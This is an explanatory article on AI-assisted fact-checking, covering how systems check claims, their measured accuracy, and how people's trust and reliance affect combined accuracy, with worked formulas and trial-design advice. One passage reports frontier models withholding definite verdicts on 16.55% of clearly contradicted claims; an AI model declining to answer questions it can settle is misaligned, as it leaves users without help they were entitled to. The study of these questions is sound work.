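# AI-assisted fact-checking: measuring how accurate people are with the AI, and how far they should trust it

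## What an AI fact-checker does and what it means to trust it well

AI-assisted fact-checking means judging whether a claim is true with help from an AI system that gives its own verdict, usually with sources or reasons. Some fact-checking organisations are trying out these systems, and many ordinary readers already use them. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests sent to the AI assistants Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025.

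A person usually decides whether to believe a claim after reading the AI's verdict, so we need to distinguish three measures of accuracy. AI accuracy is the share of claims on which the AI's verdict is correct. Unaided accuracy is the share that people judge correctly without the AI, and AI-assisted accuracy is the share they judge correctly with its help. High AI accuracy doesn't guarantee that people judge claims more accurately with the AI than without it.

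### From a claim to a verdict

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) opens with a claim that illustrates most of what a fact-checking system has to do: "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons."

Before a system can check that sentence, it has to pick it out from statements that no evidence could settle, such as a remark that Neptune is the loveliest planet. Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, call this step detection and place it before verification (weighing the evidence) and determination (reaching a judgement). Mistakes in detection are easy to overlook because readers get no warning about a claim the software never flagged.

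The Neptune sentence makes two claims, one about spacecraft and one about moons, and a careful system splits them so that it can look for evidence on each. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) similarly splits a sentence about a trade treaty into three sub-facts. A sentence is true only if every part is true, which makes long claims harder to check than short ones. Suppose a system recognises a true part as true nine times in ten, and its errors are independent. It will then accept a true two-part claim 81 times in 100 and a true three-part claim about 73 times in 100.

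The next step is retrieval, in which the system searches outside sources for passages of evidence that the person can also read. Si and colleagues' software fetched the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs for each of 200 claims. Those paragraphs contained every sentence needed to check the claim in 81.5% of cases, and at least one in 93%. The awkward cases are the 11.5% where the system found only some of the needed sentences. It might, for example, have good evidence about the moons but none about the spacecraft.

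The system then compares the claim with the evidence and gives its verdict. Many systems choose among three labels, "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information", a scheme that *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) traces to a dataset called FEVER. The Neptune claim shows why "not enough information" has to be on the list. A passage about Voyager 2's flyby in August 1989 confirms that one spacecraft got there. It doesn't rule out another, and the claim says "only one". Some newer systems respond to doubt of this kind by going back to search again, as Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) note in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*

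Finally, the system may write an explanation, which is a prose argument for its verdict. For the Neptune claim, ChatGPT cited Voyager 2 and the 14 known moons, and correctly concluded that the claim was true. When Si and colleagues prompted it to argue the opposite, it cited proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had visited, and presented the 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13". Both explanations referred to evidence from Wikipedia and read smoothly.

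AI models sometimes make statements that a source document does not support, even when they have the document. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from October 2026 on which the rate of these hallucinations ranged from 6.5% to 19.2% among the latest models from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How accurate the systems are

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates claims on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which combines precision and recall. For each rating, precision is the share of claims the model gave that rating that PolitiFact rated the same way, and recall is the share of claims PolitiFact gave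 that rating that the model rated the same way. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the six ratings. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing among six equally common ratings would score about 0.17.

Given only the claim and the name of its source, the standard models scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Versions with extended reasoning scored 0.06 higher on average, though one scored lower. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and that of the smaller GPT-4o mini by 0.35. Google's Gemini models scored lower with search than without it, and hardly ever cited a page.

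The researchers then gave the models curated evidence. For each claim, software retrieved the three, six or nine closest matches from a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles. The best score rose to 0.90, and scores rose by an average of 233% across models. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, and that they reason over it adequately.

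The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because each summary ended by stating PolitiFact's verdict and the matching summary was among the top six 98% of the time. A model could do well by finding that summary and copying its last line. Web search has a milder form of the same problem, since about 45% of the search-enabled GPT models' answers linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim. In an earlier test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Quelle and Bovet, in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), avoided this by removing PolitiFact's pages from the search results. DeVerna and colleagues describe accuracy on the six-step scale in that test as low and inconsistent, ranging from 0 to 86%.

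Good evidence does help when it comes without a verdict. In Si and colleagues' study, the Wikipedia paragraphs raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 59.5% to 78.0%. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced passages retrieved by software with passages that human annotators had marked as relevant, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. They also found that poor evidence can do harm. On a set of social-media claims about the climate, checked against some 394,000 scientific abstracts, the language models did worse with the retrieved passages than with the claim alone. Curation therefore seems to help both by giving the model the relevant passage and by keeping out misleading near-matches. The models tested were Llama 3.1 models from 2024, and stronger ones may do better with bad passages.

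DeVerna and colleagues' models are also old, dating from 2024 and early 2025. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.725 for a newer model, GPT-5.4. The model still made many errors, even though separating PolitiFact's false and mostly false claims from its true and mostly true ones is much easier than choosing among six ratings. Newer models' ratings also depend on more than the claim itself. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) showed PolitiFact claims to seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as posts from invented accounts. All seven rated a post as more likely to be false if the account had two earlier posts rated false, so a model can rate the same claim differently depending on who posts it.

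Outright errors can be rare when the evidence is clear. *LiveFact* (2026) tested frontier models on fake claims that the accompanying evidence explicitly contradicted. The models called these claims real in only 0.22% of cases, but were too cautious to give a definite verdict in 16.55%. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the user does next, because a withheld verdict prompts careful readers to check the claim themselves but doesn't help readers in a hurry.

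All of these figures should be read with some caution. Old claims and their published verdicts may be in a model's training data, and *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that performance drops on claims published after a model's knowledge cutoff. Scores also vary by subject. In Usmanova and colleagues' comparison, the best system on biomedical claims fell from a macro F1 of 0.70 to 0.31 on the climate posts. Professional fact-checkers also often disagree with one another. *Fact-check?* reports a test on 188 posts in which Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. A low score can therefore mean that the system is bad or that competent people differ on the claim.

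### Trust, reliance and the match between them

A system with error rates like these is useful to someone who knows when to believe it. The terms used to study this, trust and reliance, come from research on autopilots and industrial controllers. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude of expecting the automation to help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose, whereas reliance is a behaviour. In fact-checking, trust is how far someone expects the AI to be right, and reliance is whether their final judgement follows its verdict.

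People can trust an AI fact-checker without relying on it, or rely on it without trusting it. Lee and See point out that workload, time and self-confidence also affect reliance. A journalist who trusts the tool may skip it when on deadline, and a reader who doubts it may still follow its verdict on a claim about Neptune because they know nothing about the planet. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to record people's decisions to measure reliance.

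People can rely on automation too little or too much. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley call the first disuse, where people neglect automation that could have helped, and the second misuse, which shows up as poor monitoring and biased decisions. Lee and See give an example of each. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

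He et al. apply these terms to single pieces of AI advice. Under-reliance is failing to use the AI's help when it is correct, as when a reader who half remembers that Neptune has eight moons rejects the AI's correct verdict of "true". Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong and doing worse than one would have done unaided. The last condition matters for measurement because copying the AI's mistake doesn't lower the accuracy of someone who would have made the same mistake alone.

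Trust calibration means matching trust to how reliable the AI is, both overall and on the claim at hand. Confidence calibration, by contrast, is a property of the AI. When a well-calibrated AI gives verdicts with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. In Lee and See's terms, a person overtrusts a system when their trust exceeds what it can do, and distrusts it when their trust falls short of what it can do. Lee and See also define resolution, which is how sharply a person's trust distinguishes a more capable system from a less capable one, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole.

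A person can pass on calibration and fail on the other two. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, GPT-5.4 scored how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were, and the researchers counted those above a cut-off as false. It caught 90.8% of the false and mostly false claims but recognised only 65.7% of the true and mostly true ones. Multiplied out, those shares give approximately these counts:

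| AI verdict | Claim was false | Claim was true | Share of these verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "False" | 1,778 | 69 | 96% |
| "True" | 180 | 132 | 42% |

Overall, the AI is right on about 88% of the claims, but more than half of its "true" verdicts are wrong. A reader who gives every verdict 88% credence is therefore right about the AI's average accuracy but trusts its "true" verdicts too much.

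The 42% depends on the mix of claims, since nine in ten in this collection are false. If half had been true, and the AI had correctly identified the same shares of true and false claims, about 88% of its "true" verdicts and only 73% of its "false" ones would have been correct. Parasuraman and Riley described the same effect in alarms: when designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is, most alarms are false and operators stop using them. A user whose trust matched the AI's accuracy on one stream of claims may need to relearn how far to trust it on another, even if the AI itself hasn't changed.

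### The thesis and its three premises

Si and colleagues (2023 preprint, published at NAACL 2024) argue in their introduction that a person and an AI together perform below their potential if the person doesn't trust the AI, and that over-trusting an AI when it is wrong "could lead to catastrophic failures in high-stakes applications". They conclude that AI-assisted accuracy is what matters in real use, so improving the automated fact-checker alone is not enough. The argument's three premises need different kinds of support.

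Premise 1: AI fact-checkers make mistakes, and they are useful only when users trust their verdicts.

Premise 2: A person who does not trust the AI gives up accuracy that the two could have had together.

Premise 3: Where the stakes are high, trusting a wrong verdict can end in catastrophe.

Given the scores above, the first half of Premise 1 is hard to dispute. The second half assumes that a person makes the decision. When software settles a claim without human review, the outcome is as accurate as the AI, and people's trust in the AI doesn't affect it.

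Premise 2 holds only if the AI is right more often than the person when the two disagree. An expert loses nothing by ignoring a chatbot that does little better than chance. Trusting the AI more on every claim would lead people to accept more of its errors as well as more of its correct verdicts, so it is not the remedy.

This paper asserts premise 3 without testing it. In the experiment, 80 crowdworkers judged claims that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool them, and wrong answers harmed no one. The experiment did find over-reliance, since people did worse on claims where ChatGPT's explanation was wrong than people who had no help, but it did not measure whether over-reliance leads to catastrophe. The *Royal Majesty* makes the premise plausible for ships. In fact-checking, a false belief usually has to affect further decisions before it hurts anyone, and some of those decisions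 may prevent the harm.

Premise 3 is also in slight tension with the conclusion. Accuracy counts every error equally, so someone who gets five claims in a hundred wrong about film props scores the same as someone who gets five in a hundred wrong about drug doses. Premises 1 and 2 alone show that testing only the AI is insufficient when a person makes the final decision. If Premise 3 is also true, AI-assisted accuracy is still the place to start, but it needs a second measure that weighs errors by the harm they cause.

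## Computing the accuracy of the person and the AI together

When a person makes the final decision, AI-assisted accuracy depends on how often the AI is right, and on how well people judge claims when it is right and when it is wrong. Write p for AI accuracy, R for the share of claims people judge correctly when the AI is right, and W for the share they judge correctly when the AI is wrong. Then:

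AI-assisted accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × W

Suppose an AI is right on 80 claims out of 100. Its user accepts 72 of the 80 correct verdicts, so R is 0.90, and catches five of the 20 wrong ones, so W is 0.25. The user makes 77 correct judgements, three fewer than the AI alone, because they rejected eight correct verdicts and caught only five wrong ones.

For judgements that researchers have already collected, the formula only restates the accuracy they measured. It becomes a prediction when someone keeps the old R and W but uses a different p, for a new model or a new stream of claims.

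### Five kinds of help with the same claims

The experiment by Si and colleagues provides values of R and W for five conditions. The 200 claims came from the FoolMeTwice dataset. Half of the claims were true, and checking any of the 200 required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. The 80 participants worked in five groups of 16 and judged 20 claims each. They had no time limit and were told not to search the web. That makes 1,600 judgements, although the total printed in the paper is 1,500.

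One group saw only the claim, and another also saw the ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs. A third group saw an explanation with a verdict, written by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in the study. The "two-sided" group saw two GPT-3.5 explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the explanation shown to the third group.

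GPT-3.5's verdict was right on 78% of the 200 claims. Si and colleagues split every group's judgements by whether that verdict was right. For the groups that never saw the verdict, the split shows how hard the claims were. People without help scored 61% on the claims GPT-3.5 got right and 49%, about chance, on the claims it got wrong.

The last column below applies the formula with p = 0.78:

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right (R) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (W) | Calculated overall accuracy |
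|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 58.4% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% | 73.5% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 75.6% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% | 69.3% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 77.3% |

Si and colleagues measured an overall accuracy of 59% without help, 73% with passages and 74% with explanations. These figures differ from the calculated ones by up to two points, probably because each person saw 20 random claims, so some people saw more of GPT-3.5's mistakes than others.

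People were clearly more accurate with either passages or explanations than with no help, and the one-point difference between the two was not statistically significant. But they were much faster with explanations, taking 1.01 minutes per claim compared with 2.53 minutes with passages. In an hour, a person could check about 59 claims with explanations or about 24 with passages, and get roughly the same share wrong.

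The totals are similar, but the errors behind them are very different. People who read the explanations did better than people who read the passages when GPT-3.5 was right. When it was wrong, they did much worse, scoring 14 points below people who had no help. Seeing both sides of the argument raised W from 35% to 56%, but it lowered R from 87% to 73%, because people had to work out which of two fluent arguments was sound. GPT-3.5 was right far more often than it was wrong, so the drop in R outweighed the gain in W and overall accuracy fell.

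Showing people the passages and the explanation together gives the highest calculated accuracy, but people took the longest with both, at 2.7 minutes per claim. Si and colleagues found no significant advantage over showing the passages alone, whether GPT-3.5 was right or wrong.

The values of W are rough because each group made only about 70 judgements on claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, given 20 claims per person and a 22% error rate. In the explanation group, people's accuracy on those claims had a standard deviation of 22 points, which gives a standard error of about 5.5 points for 16 people. The group's true accuracy on them could easily be 30% or 40%.

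### Break-even points

Whether explanations or passages do better depends on p. Explanation readers have an 8-point advantage when the AI is right (87% against 79%) and a 19-point disadvantage when it is wrong (35% against 54%). The two kinds of help break even when

0.08 × p = 0.19 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 0.70. The AI has to be right about 2.4 times as often as it is wrong before its explanations are worth more than the passages. GPT-3.5, at 78%, was only a little past that point, which is why the two groups finished so close together.

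The same calculation gives a break-even AI accuracy of 0.60 between the ordinary and the two-sided explanation, and 0.58 between passages alone and passages with an explanation. Between explanations and no help, it is only 0.35. Applying the formula at an accuracy this low is risky, because an AI that is right on 35% of true-or-false claims does worse than a coin flip, and people who found this out would presumably stop following it.

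The break-even point depends on whether AI accuracy changes because of the claims or because of the model. It is 0.70 when the mix of claims shifts, so that people see more or fewer claims that GPT-3.5 gets wrong. If a better model replaced GPT-3.5 on the same 200 claims, people who read only the passages would still be 73.5% accurate. People who read the explanations reach 73.5% when p is 0.74, so that is the break-even point for deciding whether a new model's explanations should replace the passages.

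A change in the claims can also affect R and W. GPT-3.5's accuracy, p, was 80.4% when the ten paragraphs contained every sentence needed to check a claim, and 67.6% when some were missing. Passage readers also did much worse when needed sentences were missing, so the break-even of 0.70, calculated from all 200 claims, doesn't carry over to claims with incomplete evidence. The fact that 0.70 lies between GPT-3.5's two accuracy figures therefore doesn't justify showing explanations when retrieval succeeds and passages when it fails.

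### What a better AI would change

The formula also shows where the mistakes come from. In the explanation group, people sometimes rejected correct verdicts, which lowered accuracy by 0.78 × 0.13, or about 10 percentage points. They also accepted some wrong verdicts, which lowered it by 0.22 × 0.65, or about 14 points.

Now suppose that a newer model is right on 98% of the claims and that people respond to its explanations exactly as they did to GPT-3.5's:

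| AI accuracy | Lost by rejecting correct verdicts | Lost by sharing the AI's errors | AI-assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 points | 14 points | 76% |
| 98% | 13 points | 1 point | 86% |

The AI's accuracy has risen by 20 points but its users' accuracy by only about 10, because each extra point of AI accuracy adds R − W, here 0.52 of a point, to AI-assisted accuracy. Even with a perfect AI, these users would be only 87% accurate, since they would still reject 13% of its correct verdicts. Most of the errors with GPT-3.5 came from over-reliance, but nearly all of the errors with the better model would come from under-reliance.

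The calculation assumes that R and W stay the same, but they might not. People who notice that the AI is nearly always right may follow it more often, which would raise R and lower W. They may also check less. The errors that remain may be harder to catch. When people who read the explanations overruled a wrong verdict from GPT-3.5, the reason they gave most often was that the explanation contradicted itself, and a better model will presumably contradict itself less.

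When the AI is 98% accurate, changes in R affect overall accuracy much more than changes in W. W applies to only two claims in a hundred, so even if people caught none of the AI's errors, overall accuracy would fall by less than one further percentage point. Increasing R from 87% to 95% would raise it by almost eight points. To forecast overall accuracy with a strong AI, it is therefore most important to estimate R well, although W still matters a great deal where a single wrong verdict can do serious harm.

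A less restrictive version of the formula lets people respond differently to confident and unconfident verdicts. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had 1,501 people judge 30 statements each with help from GPT-4o. The researchers calibrated the AI's probability that each statement was true, then showed it to the participants. They then estimated V(x), the share of statements that people judge correctly when the AI gives a probability of x. Overall accuracy is the average of V(x), weighted by how often the AI gives each probability.

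This method assumes that V(x), rather than R and W, stays the same when the system changes what it shows people. A rating of 70% likely to be true should lead to the same accuracy whether it is the AI's rating of one statement or an average over a mixed group of statements. The assumption could fail if people's own information overlaps with the AI's, or if the wording of the message affects them.

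Agarwal and colleagues tested the method by using V(x) to predict accuracy under five designs and then running all five with new participants. Every prediction came within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. This is good evidence for the method, but all five designs used GPT-4o, so the experiment did not test whether V(x) still predicts accuracy when the model changes.

The same data show why R and W are unlikely to stay fixed. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. If a new model rates statements as certain more often, its users will probably check less, even if they respond to each level of confidence as before.

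### Comparing the result with each party alone

Whether an AI-assisted accuracy of 74% is good depends on what it is compared with. People scored 59% without help, so the explanations were useful to them. But GPT-3.5 alone scored 78%, so people would have done better by copying its verdict every time.

Someone deciding whether to give a tool to people who will judge the claims anyway needs to compare the accuracy of the person and the AI together with the person's unaided accuracy. Someone deciding whether to keep a person in the process also needs to compare it with the AI's accuracy alone. Complementarity means that the two together are more accurate than either alone, so their combined accuracy has to exceed that of the more accurate one. In fact-checking by ordinary readers, that is now often the AI.

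A person improves on the AI only by rescuing more of its wrong verdicts than they spoil of its correct ones. In terms of the formula:

(1 − p) × W > p × (1 − R)

Out of every 100 claims, people who saw GPT-3.5's explanations correctly judged about 7.7 that the AI got wrong and misjudged about 10.1 that it got right. They would have been more accurate than the AI only if its accuracy had been below 73%. For people who saw passages and explanations together, the threshold is 77%, just under GPT-3.5's actual accuracy of 78%. By these figures, none of the five groups was more accurate than the AI.

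Unaided people were right on 49% of the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong. Someone who always knew whether to follow the AI or the unaided person would therefore have scored 78 + (22 × 0.49), or about 89%. Most of that gain over the AI alone is unachievable in practice, because a person guessing at random would also be right on half of the AI's errors, and nobody could tell in advance which guesses to keep. People can reliably correct the AI's errors only if they have knowledge that the AI lacks.

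*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) argues formally that collaboration depends on the joint distribution of the two parties' predictions, meaning how often each is right given what the other has predicted. Confidence calibration doesn't provide that information. A well-calibrated AI may be wrong on exactly the claims the person also gets wrong, in which case the person can't correct its errors. The paper suggests that collaboration can work if one party looks only for obvious errors by the other.

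Agarwal and colleagues' participants came closer to complementarity than Si and colleagues' did. They judged 73.5% of statements correctly, and GPT-4o alone would have scored 73.3%. The researchers used V(x) to predict that people would score 67.3% without the AI's help. Participants' overall accuracy was close to the AI's because large gains on some statements offset large losses on others. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time, 12 points better than the AI. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying it. In He and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the losses were larger than the gains, and participants averaged 66% with help from an AI that was right on 70% of the claims.

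### How often people and AI beat the better of the two

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked how common complementarity is across many kinds of task. They screened 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, described 106 experiments and gave 370 effect sizes.

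The researchers measured each effect with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a meta-analysis combine experiments that scored people in different ways.

People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an average g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone, with an average g of +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). Individual accuracy in Si and colleagues' explanation group had a standard deviation of 9 points. With that much variation, the loss would be about two points and the gain about six.

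The estimated gain over people alone may be too high. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing such a gain were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

The results also varied with whether people or the AI did better alone, and with the type of task. Adding the AI improved on people's performance when people were better than the AI (g = +0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). When the task was to choose among fixed options, as a fact-checker does when labelling a claim true or false, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone (g = −0.27). On tasks such as writing or drawing, the average was positive (g = +0.19) but not significantly different from zero.

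Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Participants sorted hotel reviews into real and fake ones, or identified birds in photographs. The table sets these results beside those of the two fact-checking experiments:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
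| Fake hotel reviews (Cabrera and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs (Cabrera and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Wikipedia claims with explanations (Si and colleagues) | 59% | 78% | 74% |
| Wikipedia statements with probabilities (Agarwal and colleagues) | 67.3% (predicted) | 73.3% | 73.5% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. The bird result fits this idea, and so does the fake-review result, where people alone were barely better than chance.

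The "AI" in this experiment was a set of prepared answers. The researchers made 73% of them correct but told participants that the AI was 90% accurate. They concentrated the errors in two kinds of items, and one group saw a warning whenever an item was of either kind. The figure of 69% appears to come from this group, which was on average 14 points more accurate than unaided people. Without the warnings, the AI's answers did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews.

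The warnings also worked differently in the two tasks. On the reviews, people who saw the warnings did no better where the AI was weak, probably because they didn't know what to answer instead. They improved by following the AI more on the other items. On the birds, people could tell two species of woodpecker apart without help, did worse when they saw the AI's mistaken answer, and recovered when a warning came with it. To correct an AI, people need some knowledge of their own as well as a hint that the AI may be wrong.

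People who are more accurate than the AI may also gain nothing from its help. In Cabrera and colleagues' third task, classifying satellite images, unaided participants scored about 90%, well above the AI. Neither the AI's answers nor the warnings significantly changed participants' overall accuracy.

A person and an AI seem more likely to outperform either one alone when they are about equally accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that most earlier studies of AI explanations used an AI far more accurate than its users. In one such study, on fake reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with an AI that scored 87% by itself. The researchers therefore picked test items on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person. In experiments with 1,626 people, on the sentiment of beer and book reviews and on law-school admission questions, people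 working with the AI were more accurate than either alone in every condition. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy beyond showing the AI's confidence. Because the researchers chose items to match the AI's accuracy to people's, their results show that the combination can beat both, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

The experiments in the meta-analysis all appeared before July 2023, and AI models have improved a great deal since. If the pattern holds, a stronger AI makes complementarity harder to reach. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in judging the statements from their own study. The most accurate arrangement would still send a substantial share of the statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI judge them all. The estimate assumes that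 people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

It can make sense to keep a person involved even when the AI scores higher, because law or policy may require a human decision, and a person who lowers average accuracy slightly may still prevent a rare and very serious error. But an organisation can't assume that its reviewers improve accuracy. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* reports Vaccaro's observation that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have, and it recommends randomised comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

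### Why a more accurate AI can be a worse teammate

So far p has stood for the quality of the AI. But two models with similar accuracy can lead to different values of R and W, and people may be more accurate with the less accurate model.

Imagine a fact-checker who accepts the AI's verdict whenever it is confident and checks the claim herself whenever it is not. She is right on 80% of the claims she checks. Two models each give confident verdicts on 60 claims out of 100:

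| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 confident verdicts | 54 | 58 |
| Correct on the 40 unsure verdicts | 26 | 20 |
| AI accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| Correct after the fact-checker's work | 54 + 32 = 86 | 58 + 32 = 90 |

Model B is less accurate than Model A, but the fact-checker and Model B are more accurate together. Model B's extra errors fall on claims that she was going to check anyway, so they don't lower the combined accuracy. Model A gives a larger share of its wrong answers confidently, with no sign that something may be wrong, and she accepts them. W in the formula is therefore 56% with Model A and 73% with Model B.

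Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, turn this idea into a method for training models. In their setting a user either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the problem alone. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses β points, and solving the problem alone costs λ points of effort. If the user is right with probability a when working alone, accepting is the better choice whenever the AI's confidence is at least

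a − λ / (1 + β)

For a user who never makes mistakes but loses half a point for the effort, with β = 1, the threshold is 0.75. Below that, the user ignores the AI's answer, so it doesn't affect the result. Ordinary training still optimises the model's answers on those cases. The researchers instead trained models to maximise the expected score of the user and the AI together.

On an artificial dataset built to show the effect, the method made a simple linear model about 16 points less accurate, but the expected joint score rose by about 0.1, as did the score from counting actual right and wrong decisions.

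The results on real data were weaker. The researchers trained two types of model on each of four datasets, which covered credit lending, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The expected score usually rose, but that score relies on the model's stated confidence. When the researchers counted actual right and wrong decisions, the joint score fell in all eight cases. Instead of testing real people, they simulated a perfectly rational user who fully believed the AI's stated confidence. The study therefore shows that the most accurate model isn't always the best one for a person to work with, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to train a better one.

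Alex Moehring, who worked on the GPT-4o experiment, suggests another approach in an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. He says that people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's, and proposes training AI tools to focus on what the user isn't already looking at. In fact-checking, that might mean a system that searches specialist databases for a journalist who has already read the news coverage. Such a tool could score lower than a general one when tested alone and still correct more of the journalist's mistakes.

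## Designing a trial that can show whether the AI helps

To estimate R and W, researchers need an experiment in which some people judge claims with the AI's help and others judge the same claims without it. If researchers assign the help at random, the groups differ on average only in whether they get it. The results still depend on the claims, the verdicts counted as correct, the groups (or "arms") compared, the participants, the outcome measured and the number of judgements.

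DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, ran a trial that illustrates all of these choices. They showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it on social media. Each group had four arms. The control arm saw only the headlines. In the "forced" arm, a reply from ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) appeared under every headline. In the "optional" arm, participants could click a button to reveal the reply. The last arm saw fact-checks written by people.

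The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe. Compared with the control arm, discernment was 4.5 points lower in the forced arm and 0.3 points lower in the optional arm, and neither difference was statistically significant. It was 18 points higher with human fact-checks. The trial doesn't show that people ignore AI fact-checkers, or that fact-checks work only when a person writes them.

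### Which claims

ChatGPT's verdicts on the 40 headlines were:

| | "True" | "Unsure" | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

It caught 90% of the false headlines but confirmed only 15% of the true ones, so it was right on 21 of the 40.

The control arm's discernment was 39 points. When half the claims are true, accuracy is the average of the share of true claims people believe and the share of false claims they reject, which equals 50% plus half of discernment. Participants without help were therefore right about 70% of the time, compared with 53% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT could help them little except through its "false" verdicts, of which 18 were correct and four were wrong.

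The choice of headlines may have contributed to ChatGPT's poor score. The false ones came from Snopes, a fact-checking site, and were older than the true ones, which came from outlets such as the *New York Times* and Fox News. The false stories were therefore more likely to be in ChatGPT's training data. The researchers also left the publisher's name out of their prompt, although it was a useful clue that participants could see. If an AI does much better on false claims than on true ones, testers should check whether the two sets also differ in date or source.

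A random sample of the claims that a tool will be used to check gives the right value of p and the right mix of true and false claims. But it may contain few AI errors and many claims that everyone gets right. Researchers can avoid this by constructing the set. DeVerna and colleagues, for example, chose their 40 headlines from 317 after a pretest, and balanced them for party, familiarity and believability. However, overall accuracy on a constructed set doesn't predict accuracy in use unless the researchers reweight the results.

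The difficulty of the claims also affects whether a trial can show a benefit. If people already get nearly everything right, no tool can help them much, and if the claims are too hard, people may simply copy the AI. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) saw the second problem in the pilot for *ChatBench*, in which people answered exam questions with a chatbot's help. On college mathematics, people tended to accept the chatbot's first answer without much discussion, so the researchers used fewer of those questions.

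### Whose ground truth

To score people's answers, researchers need a reference verdict for each claim. Claims written from a source text, like the Wikipedia claims in Si and colleagues' experiment, have fairly reliable answers but may differ from the claims people argue about. Professional fact-checkers' verdicts cover real disputes, but in the test described earlier the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59% of the time.

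Random errors in the reference verdicts make a useful tool look less useful. Suppose people judge a share a of true-or-false claims correctly, and the reference is wrong on a share e, independently of what people answer. Their measured accuracy is then

a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e = e + a × (1 − 2e)

so any difference between two arms shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. If the reference is wrong one time in ten, a 10-point gain looks like an 8-point gain, and researchers need about 56% more judgements to detect it. Two fact-checkers who each made errors at that rate, independently, would agree on 82% of claims. Much lower agreement on true-or-false verdicts suggests a less reliable reference.

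Errors that the AI shares with the reference make the AI look more helpful than it is, because the trial counts people as correct when they follow the AI to a wrong verdict. This can happen when the AI finds the reference verdict online and repeats it, as models with web search could do with PolitiFact's articles.

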